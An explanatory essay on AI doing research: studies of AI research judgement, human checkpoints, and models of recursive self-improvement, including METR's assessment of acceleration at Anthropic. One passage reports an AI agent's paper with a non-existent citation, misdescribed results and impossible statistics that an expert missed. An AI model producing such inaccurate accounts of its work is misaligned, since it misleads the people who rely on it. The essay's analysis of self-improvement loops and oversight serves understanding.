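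There is far less evidence about handing frontier science to AI. The papers from FARS show that AI can do every step of a small machine learning project, but not that the results are worth having. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are much more impressive, but they appeared too late for any of the large studies to cover. Kusumegi and colleagues' data end in June 2024, before models that reason at length became common. Hill and Stein's data also end in 2024, while Hao and colleagues' and Bekkerman and colleagues' continue into 2025. Any modest effects these studies find are therefore very weak evidence of how the agents that solved Navier–Stokes will affect science.

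Newer data alone won't settle the matter if researchers keep counting papers, because counting gives the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture the same weight as each of the 166 papers from FARS. An experiment would be more useful. A drug company with 20 similar projects could let AI choose the next test in ten of them, picked at random, and its scientists choose in the other ten. After two years, it could compare how many of each group's findings other laboratories had reproduced.

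## Which research judgements AI can make

How much of research people need to keep doing themselves depends partly on which judgements AI can make. In the chapter *AI in Science*, the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) describe research as a search through combinations of ideas. New ideas mostly combine old ones, and as ideas accumulate, there are soon too many combinations to try. Ten ideas can form 1,023 combinations, and 300 can form about 2 × 10^90, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

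One model divides research into four stages: finding a question, finding an idea that might answer it, designing something to test, and testing it. The model multiplies a team's productivity at each stage to get its overall productivity. If AI made a team ten times as good at design but half as good at finding questions, the team would be only five times as productive overall.

So far AI has helped most with design. Agrawal and colleagues credit Hassabis with three conditions that make a problem suitable for AI: too many possibilities to try them all, a clear measure of success, and plenty of real or simulated data. The search for a molecule that sticks to a faulty protein can meet all three. If only one molecule in a million sticks, a team picking at random will probably need hundreds of thousands of tests to find one. If an AI model suggests molecules that each have a 1% chance of sticking,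 the team will need about 100 tests on average.

The first two stages usually offer much less data. A scientist notices something surprising, guesses at an explanation and decides whether the guess is worth pursuing. Agrawal and colleagues think this requires human judgement, which they define as the ability to see what a fact or possibility implies and how much it matters. In one of their examples, Ludwig and Mullainathan used software to study why a defendant's face helps to predict whether a judge will jail them before trial. The software altered mug shots to make release more likely. People who compared the two versions saw that the altered faces looked better groomed and fuller. The software found a pattern that people had missed, but people had to put it into words before anyone could test it.

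Agrawal and colleagues assume that, for roughly the next ten years, human judgement will be indispensable where data are scarce, but they don't rule out AI catching up. They point out that much human skill is tacit, meaning people can't fully explain it, but accept that a neural network might learn it from examples. A shortage of data isn't a permanent barrier either, because quick, reliable feedback can make up for it, as in mathematics.

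King gives a similar list of strengths. Machines can search more literature than any person, keep track of the probabilities of a huge number of hypotheses, and run simulations without getting tired. People have more practical laboratory know-how and are better at dealing with the physical world, working with others, taking moral responsibility and recognising which questions are important. King says each task should go to whoever is shown to do it best, so the list should change as the evidence does. Most of that evidence comes from AI research, because researchers have tested AI's judgement most there.

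### Choosing what to study

AI companies still leave this decision to people. High-level planning made up very little of the output of OpenAI's agents, but OpenAI measured output in tokens, which are small pieces of text. That measure understates the importance of planning, because a decision to abandon a project can fit in one sentence while the code for the next project may run to thousands of lines.

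In February and March 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, assessed the use of agents inside four leading AI companies. According to *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), METR found no sign that any of the four let agents choose research topics or decide how to spend money. But this shows only what the companies have chosen to delegate. They might keep these decisions for people even if AI made them well.

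*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models can judge research proposals. Experienced AI safety researchers scored proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored the proposals again. Other models then had to say which of two proposals the researchers had preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers agreed with the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time.

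The gap seems real, but the human standard isn't very reliable. Before their discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues reached 77% by keeping only confident judgements on pairs with clearly different scores. Even these judgements record which proposals the researchers preferred, not which would have worked, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would also have scored below 100%.

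### Coming up with ideas

In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked over 100 researchers in natural language processing to write research ideas or to review ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI model had written them. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. Many people took this to mean that AI would soon be good at choosing research.

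The follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), showed why such ratings can mislead. Si and his colleagues randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each, 24 from AI and 19 from people. The researchers spent roughly 100 hours carrying out each idea, and new reviewers rated the finished projects. According to the summary in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), reviewers had rated the expected effectiveness of the AI ideas at 6.00 and the human ideas at 4.83 before anyone tried them. Afterwards the scores were 4.13 and 4.78. The final difference was not statistically significant, but the AI ideas had lost almost two points and the human ideas almost nothing. The researchers had changed only details of the experiments, so the fall was probably due to the ideas themselves.

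Those models are now old, but newer studies have found a similar weakness. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write over 90,000 proposals in four areas of computing, using only papers published up to 2025. They then measured how similar the proposals were to papers that people published in 2026. Their baseline was the similarity among the 2026 papers themselves, because human papers on the same subject also differ from one another. The proposals reached about 26% of that baseline in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas.

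The proposals matched human papers on the problem and the reason for studying it much more often than on the method. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) reports the same pattern. For the best idea the systems produced for each paper, 42% of the checks on the research problem found a match, but only 12% of the checks on the method did. AI may therefore have at least as much trouble finding a good way to answer a question as finding a good question, although people often assume it only needs someone to give it the question.

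A proposal that differs from what people went on to do isn't necessarily worse. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model that Zhong and colleagues tested, matched the most human ideas but received the lowest quality ratings. The researchers therefore also asked 11 reviewers to rate 192 proposals and papers without knowing their source. On a scale of 0 to 100, the AI's proposals scored 50 for expected success and the human work scored 71. Proposals that resembled no human paper scored 47, so few of them seem to have been good ideas that people had overlooked.

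This comparison favours people because researchers seldom publish ideas that fail, so the human work had already survived a test that the AI's proposals had not. Most of the models were also small or cheap, and the strongest models might do better. The pattern also appears outside computing. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compares AI-written and human economics papers and finds that the AI papers were 2.23 standard deviations worse in the quality of their ideas and 0.90 worse in execution.

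### Picking the next experiment

AI does best at deciding what to try next on a problem that someone has already defined. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the most careful test of this. In each of eight AI research tasks, a model or a human expert described experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent wrote and ran the code. Every model and expert used the same coding agent and had 40 hours of computing on a single chip, so differences in the results came mainly from judgement.

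Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient, meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. It also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. Leading models' efficiency by this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts' have improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months.

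Jaffe and Sherburn chose only tasks with a score that a computer could calculate quickly. They say that research taste also includes picking interesting problems, which they didn't test.

The best-known contest between agents and people was on the problem of how well a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic's agents scored 97% and two human researchers scored 23%. The agents designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another, but they worked for a total of 800 hours. The researchers had a week, so if each worked 40 hours, the agents had ten times as long. The result shows that a laboratory can now buy a lot of competent trial and error fairly cheaply, but not that an agent has better judgement than a researcher given the same amount of time.

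In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. Their agents proposed training methods and data that significantly reduced all ten while largely preserving the models' general ability. Anthropic cautions that such tests are only a stand-in for real-world behaviour, and that nobody checked whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks.

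### Where researchers went off course

Anthropic also compared models' judgement with that of its own researchers, using records of their work with its model Claude from January to March 2026. The sessions involved open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher had pursued a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed several models the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

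Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, won 64%.

Anthropic acknowledges that the design favours AI because it uses moments when the researcher had done badly, so almost any sensible alternative might have looked better. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If 30% of a researcher's moves were poor and 70% were strong, the best model would have the better suggestion about 33% of the time (0.3 × 64% + 0.7 × 20%), so letting it make every decision would make the research worse. It could still be useful as a second opinion if researchers can recognise its good suggestions.

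The judging also has two weaknesses. The judge had the outcome of the researcher's step but could only estimate the outcome of the model's suggestion, because nobody carried it out. The judge also belonged to the same family of models as the ones it was judging. The improvement from 51% to 64%, or about 17 more wins, is more informative than either figure alone because both models were tested on the same moments with the same kind of judge.

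Agents seem worse at choosing among their own ideas. Kanke gave six leading models seven recent papers on language processing, and had each model propose five small experiments at a time, predict the results and rank the experiments. Other agents then ran almost all of them. AI reviewers considered 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new, which is impressive at a few dollars each. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

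The experiment a model ranked highest was the one the reviewers valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick, but picking the experiment it wrote down first worked about as well. The models tended to write down obvious experiments first and then rank them highly. For one paper, all four of the larger models began with the same experiment, whether they worked alone or in a team. Kanke had no human researchers for comparison, so people might rank their ideas no better. The reviewers were also AI models, and they too favoured obvious experiments.

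### Long projects and hidden mistakes

A long project requires many such decisions, and one bad decision can waste the work that follows. This is probably one reason why people had to step in on just over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully in the six months to July 2026. That figure counts answering a small question the same as rescuing a failing project, and it includes models that OpenAI has since replaced.

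Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tried a harder test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents the central questions of two good unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. The test covered only two papers and predates the newest models. But unlike the agents in TasteVal, these agents had no score they could use to check whether they were getting closer.

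An expert may not notice what has gone wrong either. In May 2026, Togelius asked Anthropic's coding agent to write a complete paper in his field. *Where we're at* (Togelius, 2026), which he sent to two mailing lists for games researchers, describes the result. He used a single prompt, which told the agent to come up with the idea, run the experiments and not stop until it had a paper it was proud of. It finished in about an hour. Togelius found the paper boring and a little thin, but he saw no major errors and thought it had a decent chance of acceptance at several conferences. He worried that anyone with a $20 subscription could now produce 100 papers for the next deadline.

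Peter Mawhorter, another researcher on the list, replied with 18 serious faults. He then revealed that he had made up most of them, to show how hard it is to tell which faults such a paper has. He said some were real, even though he had looked only briefly. The discussion misdescribed the results, some of the statistics were practically impossible given the paper's own numbers, and one of the cited articles didn't exist. He thought any one of these should have led to rejection. He estimated that checking the code properly would take at least as much work as writing it from scratch.

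This is only one paper, and Togelius was running an experiment rather than preparing to submit it. But he is an expert in the subject, and he missed errors that a colleague found quickly. If experts usually read AI's papers that way, people will still decide which results to trust, but they won't do it well. AI reviewers could help catch invented references and bad statistics, but *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviews focus too much on technical validity and too little on whether a paper says anything new.

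### Decision points for people

Some developers deal with these weaknesses by requiring a person to decide at fixed points. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for economics with two such points. A researcher chooses a question from a list the system drew up, and at the end decides whether the paper is good enough to publish. In between, agents collect the data, run the statistical analysis, write the paper and revise it after an automated review.

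Zhu and Wang ran the system 14 times on large collections of survey, historical and medical data. Twelve runs produced a complete paper with no other human help, for about a dollar each. The system inspects the data before it proposes questions, and 87% of its questions were feasible. When the same model knew only the dataset's name and general subject, 41% were. It most often failed by proposing to study something the dataset didn't record.

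An automatic check can remove many bad questions before a person sees them, but a feasible question can still be pointless, so the researcher has to choose. Zhu and Wang let the researcher reject the whole list and ask for another, so the researcher isn't forced to pick from a handful of dull options.

A bigger problem is that important judgements are made between the two decision points. Zhu and Wang mention that different teams can get meaningfully different answers to the same question from the same data because they analyse it differently. In their system, agents choose how to analyse the data. A researcher who sees only the finished paper could easily approve an unreasonable analysis, much as Togelius overlooked the impossible statistics. A third decision point, before the analysis begins, would probably help more than a careful reading at the end.

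Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026), in *pAI/MSc*, allow for more human involvement. They want their system to turn a researcher's hypothesis into a serious paper on machine-learning theory with at most ten human interventions, made whenever the researcher thinks necessary. They found organising a project, proofreading and keeping records surprisingly easy to automate. In March 2026, they thought people were still needed to judge novelty, choose what to compare a method with, check difficult mathematics and decide what a paper was really about. Within a few months, computer-checked proofs had taken over much of the mathematical checking.

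### A skill that scales or one that needs slow feedback

Anthropic suggests that research judgement may be like explaining why a joke is funny, which AI models were bad at for a while and then learned. The trend that Jaffe and Sherburn found and the improvement on the 129 moments both support this view. Developers can also train judgement directly. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan collected pairs of competing ideas from public leaderboards, which record how well each idea worked, and trained a small model to predict which idea did better. Anthropic adds that AI research seldom depends on brilliant insights. Most of it is making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and AI is already good at that.

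Abdelmoneum and colleagues say this might not carry over to the rest of science, because many of the recent successes of agents came on narrow tasks, with tests that take minutes and scores that a computer can calculate. Academic research often has none of these advantages. The importance of a discovery may become clear only years later, and no single score captures whether a result is new, correct and worth having.

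Training on results may also improve the wrong thing. For *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Si, Yang and colleagues built a system that automatically carries out AI-generated ideas. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that when the researchers rewarded a model for ideas that worked, its average idea improved but its best ideas did not. A laboratory looking for a discovery would rather have one excellent idea and 99 bad ones than 100 slightly improved ones.

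Each side is probably right about some judgements. Where feedback takes hours, as in much of computing, AI already designs experiments about as well as good researchers, and it will probably soon do so much better. There is little evidence that AI has good judgement when feedback takes years, and no quick way to gather that evidence. A funder could have a model rank this year's grant proposals and check in 2036 which projects had succeeded, but nobody would still be using that model by then.

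Slow feedback is a problem for people too. A senior scientist may see how 30 projects turn out in a career, which isn't much to learn from, and the safety researchers' disagreement suggests that experts haven't all learned the same lessons. An AI model could study thousands of past projects. Most would be successes, because failures are seldom published, but scientists reading the literature have the same problem. The case for relying on people here is that they have a longer record than AI does and can answer for their decisions, not that they have proved good at making these judgements.

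How long people stay ahead depends on whether a model that learns good judgement from quick tasks can apply it to slow ones. Baig and colleagues' results suggest that models don't yet do this. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models available, did little better than chance at predicting which proposals researchers would prefer. But the test used only 92 pairs of proposals, so each model's score could be off by ten percentage points, and a model that disagrees with researchers isn't always wrong.

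Some choices would remain even if this kind of learning worked perfectly. A government can't determine by experiment whether malaria matters more than black holes, and Heidari and Mohseni's argument for leaving that choice to people doesn't depend on AI being bad at it. But a funder may make such choices once a year, while a research team decides what to try next every day. People could therefore keep choosing the aims while AI makes nearly all the other judgements, first in computing and later in medicine, where it takes longer to find out whether each decision was right.

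## Whether automated research speeds up AI itself

AI models already make many of the day-to-day judgements in AI research, and this research, unlike most other sciences, produces results that can improve those models. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the idea of a runaway loop of self-improvement to the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

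There is good reason to question whether automated research speeds up AI progress. Better AI makes research go faster, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more research. AI progress accelerates only if the gain in research speed outweighs this growing difficulty.

### How the loop works

Eth and Davidson (2025) compare the two effects with a simple model in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research group Forethought. AI gets better when companies use more computing power, either by spending more or buying better chips. It also gets better when researchers improve the software, which here means everything except the chips, including training methods and data. Eth and Davidson assume that AI does all the software research and that the number of chips stays the same.

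Suppose the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

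If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on. These times add up to eight months, when progress in the model becomes infinite. That can't happen, because physical limits constrain what a fixed set of chips can do, but nobody knows how far above today's AI those limits are.

Eth and Davidson sum up the balance in one number, r, which is how many times software doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. To double software once, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. The AI workforce has meanwhile doubled, which halves the time. So

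time for a doubling / time for the previous one = 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. For example, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last if r is 2, and twice as long if r is 0.5. The table applies the formula, assuming the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months until software is 32 times better | Months until it is about 1,000 times better |
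|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 31 | 1,023 |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 10 | 53 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.8 | 3.3 |

Progress can still be dramatic when r is below 1. With an r of 0.7, software would become about 30 times better in the first year. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly as fast as leading AI was improving in early 2025 from better software and more chips combined. But the same rate would matter more because AI would already be able to do all of the research.

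### How large r is

Eth and Davidson's best figure comes from Epoch AI, which estimated r for image recognition at 1.4. The efficiency of image-recognition software doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. r is roughly the time research effort takes to double divided by the time efficiency takes to double, so 1.4 would fit with research effort doubling about every 12 or 13 months. Epoch used a more elaborate method. Its preliminary analysis suggested that r for language models was at least as high.

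The estimate's range, 0.8 to 2.4, is too wide to settle the question, because it includes both a loop that fades and one that accelerates quickly. Epoch also measured research effort by counting researchers, which mismeasures effort if the average researcher became better or worse over the decade.

A bigger problem is that researchers also had far more computing power for experiments by the end of the decade, so some of the gains that the estimate credits to extra researchers probably came from extra experiments. If so, adding AI researchers without adding chips would achieve less than the estimate implies. But efficiency leaves out improvements that let AI do entirely new things, and counting those would raise r.

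There is also no reason r should stay constant. In December 2026, Huxiu, a Chinese business site, published an essay arguing that self-improvement would probably follow an S-shaped curve, fast at first and then slower as the easy gains run out. Eth and Davidson agree that r must eventually fall, but can't say whether it would fall before or after AI had become far more capable than people.

### Limits on computing power and time

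AI researchers need chips both to run themselves and to run their experiments. If research output follows a Cobb–Douglas formula that gives equal weight to labour and computing power for experiments, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding experiments increases output by only about 41% (a factor of the square root of two). With an r of 1.4, each doubling would then take about 16% longer than the last, instead of 18% less time. Progress would accelerate only if r were above 2.

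Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power an experiment needs, so the same chips could run more and more experiments. Over the past decade, researchers have learned to train a model of a given quality with much less computing power. If the number of useful experiments doubled each time software efficiency doubled, the tipping point would go back to 1.

How much this helps depends on the size of the experiments. An idea that works in a small model sometimes fails in a large one, so researchers have to test the most important ideas at close to full size. If companies use every efficiency gain to train a more capable model on all their chips, they can't run more full-size experiments than before.

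Training time is another limit, because a new generation of models can take months to train and can't start doing research until it is ready. If software became twice as efficient, a company could halve the training time, but the new model would be no better than the last one. To get a better model sooner, the company would have to divide the gain between speed and quality, so the feedback loop would run more slowly than in the simple model.

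OpenAI's researchers appear to have plenty of uses for chips. In August 2026 the company imposed new security rules on work with its Astra model. According to OpenAI, the computing power used for Astra-class models in certain training workloads fell by 59% the following week, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity on the same chips. If chips had been plentiful, many of those freed would probably have stood idle. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other obstacles disappear.

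### What a human share would do to the loop

Reserving some work for people would also limit the loop. Under the bottleneck formula, if people do a twentieth of the research and nothing can replace their part, research can go at most 20 times faster. Once it reaches that speed, the amount of research done each month stops growing. Even with an r of 2, each doubling of software would then take about 1.4 times as long as the one before.

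The restraint is weaker if more AI work can make up for less human work. Under Cobb–Douglas with an r of 1.4, progress would keep accelerating as long as AI's share of the work was above about 71%. In AI R&D, leaving research judgement to people for the sake of understanding would therefore also slow AI's self-improvement, but might not stop it.

### More code and more agents

By these standards the loop is still incomplete, because people make many of the decisions at every leading company. The companies have published a good deal about how much of the work their models do. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before it introduced its coding agent in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer there added eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

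Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI may write longer code than a person would, and people use it for jobs that nobody would otherwise have started. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that together cut one kind of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to work on it for that long, so the fixes didn't speed up its next model by four years.

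Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what eight times as much code implies for research. He assumed that each line was as good and concise as before, and every economic model he tried then implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. Kwa says others at METR disagree. The assumption is also doubtful, because many of Anthropic's own staff believed that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and had only just caught up by May 2026.

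Anthropic also gives each new model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without breaking the code. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The result depends heavily on how much waste the starting code contains, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up in real training. Its engineers have presumably removed most of the obvious waste from the code that trains its largest models.

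The extra code has moved the bottleneck to review. Anthropic found that people couldn't review changes as fast as Claude produced them, so Claude now reviews them too. The company tested this review on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Staff have also come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

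OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday is an even less direct measure. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that this equals 24.8 hours of agthe agents' running time for every eight-hour human day. The total includes agents that run in parallel and agents that other agents start, so five agents that each spend an hour on the same bad idea add five hours to it.

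OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its median researcher was using over $600 worth of computing a day on agents, at public prices, and one in ten was using over $7,000 worth. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record that month, but the company had also acquired many more chips since 2025, which could explain part of the rise.

More convincing evidence is that OpenAI's researchers posted fewer requests for technical help on one of the main internal channels. The company knows of no other human-run channel where requests rose to make up the difference. A team that used to hold regular sessions to help colleagues fix their experiments also stopped holding them. Agents seem to have removed a real source of delay, though OpenAI doesn't estimate how much time this saved.

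### An outside assessment of Anthropic

Measuring whether automated research speeds up AI requires knowing how fast the models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt by outsiders. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

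The main public evidence is an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to such tests than other companies' models.

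METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration in AI progress. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, though it thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, but researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

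Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of what METR found most informative. Salvaggio points out that the assessment appeared shortly before Anthropic's planned share listing, in which the company hoped to be valued at $1.4 trillion. Anthropic might therefore have welcomed the news that its models are helping to build better ones.

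METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, and one of its staff turned down a job there during the work. Its conclusion is also awkward for the company. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes that threshold as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic put it just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher.

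METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks the models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration, but she took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the removed evidence.

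### What a doubled pace implies

Cotra argues that AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If each had contributed half of past progress and computing power kept growing as before, software would have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If software had contributed two-thirds, it would have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about how much AI contributed.

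Researchers also need experiments to improve software. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, making software progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so Cotra raises her rough estimate to ten times as much. Anthropic's staff report about a twelvefold gain. Cotra compares a tenfold increase to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside, which is more useful than giving each of them nine assistants.

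The same arithmetic shows how strongly computing power limits the loop. Making researchers ten times as fast only about doubles the rate of progress. Still assuming that software used to contribute half of progress, reaching four times the old rate would require software to improve seven times as fast. That would take 49 times as much labour, even before allowing for harder problems. A second doubling would therefore be much harder to achieve than the first, though not impossible, since AI labour is easy to copy.

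These figures depend on the Cobb–Douglas assumption. If computing power and labour are worse substitutes than it implies, ten times as much labour might not have been enough to double progress, and METR's estimate would be harder to believe. If they are better substitutes, a smaller increase in labour could have been enough. Staff estimates are a weak check, because earlier METR research found that software developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

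### Google's two accounts

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

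By September, AI had made 91.3% of the code changes at Google DeepMind, according to Huxiu. But only 11.9% of the changes that staff proposed for the shared codebase counted as fully autonomous, meaning that a person gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions. The other 88.1% include both changes that needed a few short corrections and changes where a person rewrote the core, so the 11.9% figure may understate how independently Google's AI works.

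A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, appeared to say the opposite. In an interview published on November 29, he told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the company's Gemini 4 models and in how quickly they came out. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that AI improves itself without people.

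Both statements could be true. AI that generates training data and fixes bugs can help a company release more versions of a model without making its best model improve any faster. Kavukcuoglu also made his remark three releases later, and he seems to use "recursive self-improvement" for any help that AI gives in building its successor. A company has some reason to sound cautious in a safety report and impressive in an interview. The report is better evidence because it assesses whether the overall rate of progress changed, while Kavukcuoglu didn't say how much faster anything went.

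If Google and Anthropic are both right, heavy use of AI for coding doesn't automatically speed up progress. Anthropic may have better models or use them better. The two companies also measure capability differently, and an index can fail to show an acceleration when scores are already near its maximum.

### Changes in the pace of AI as a whole

Outsiders can also track AI progress through published tests, which don't depend on what companies choose to reveal about their research. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the best model that didn't reason at length before answering was OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2024, with a score of 128.8, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, with a score of 135.8.

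Models that reason at length have improved about two to three times as fast as models that don't on three of the four measures Epoch AI examined. They also brought a one-off jump in performance when they appeared. Epoch cautions that other curves fit nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It is the closest of the four to AI research because it tests models on writing machine-learning programs for unusual problems.

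This earlier acceleration probably had little to do with AI doing research. It came when developers began to train models to reason and let them use more computing power for each answer. A good idea from people can therefore speed up progress sharply, so a single fast year at one company doesn't prove that a feedback loop has begun. METR compared Anthropic's latest year with a period that already included the first reasoning models, which makes the result more impressive, but another new training method could have a similar effect. For the industry as a whole, METR's figure of 1.4 is probably a better guide than 1.9.

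Public scores can also miss progress inside companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest steady progress with one jump, when Mythos appeared. Adding newer models the company used internally raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made a lasting acceleration look more likely than a single jump.

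Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that capability tests may not show how far companies have automated their research or what the consequences are. They propose also tracking other things, including whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety and whether people can still oversee the research. A capability index would not show, for example, that a company had doubled its progress in a year while its ability to check the work stayed the same.

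### When AI might take over the research

Forecasts have become much bolder as this evidence has appeared. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, began by observing that, if trends held, agents might in under a decade match human researchers on difficult projects that take months. It also cited some economic models in which automated research would compress many years of progress into months.

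In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that the length of the tasks AI could complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Its author gave a median estimate of three years until artificial general intelligence, but expected this growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly increasing the share of their computing power used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures, and that share couldn't keep rising as fast.

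According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also forecast a smaller speed-up for 2026 than METR found at Anthropic, only 1.15 to 1.3 times. After METR's assessment appeared in November, Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

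Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away on the same reasoning. Both think the extrapolation could easily fail, and it relies heavily on one year of data from one company.

It also depends on no obstacle appearing soon. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's finding deserves weight because its staff saw data that other forecasters haven't. But Anthropic removed the details of the bottlenecks it expects, so outsiders can't judge whether METR considered the right ones.

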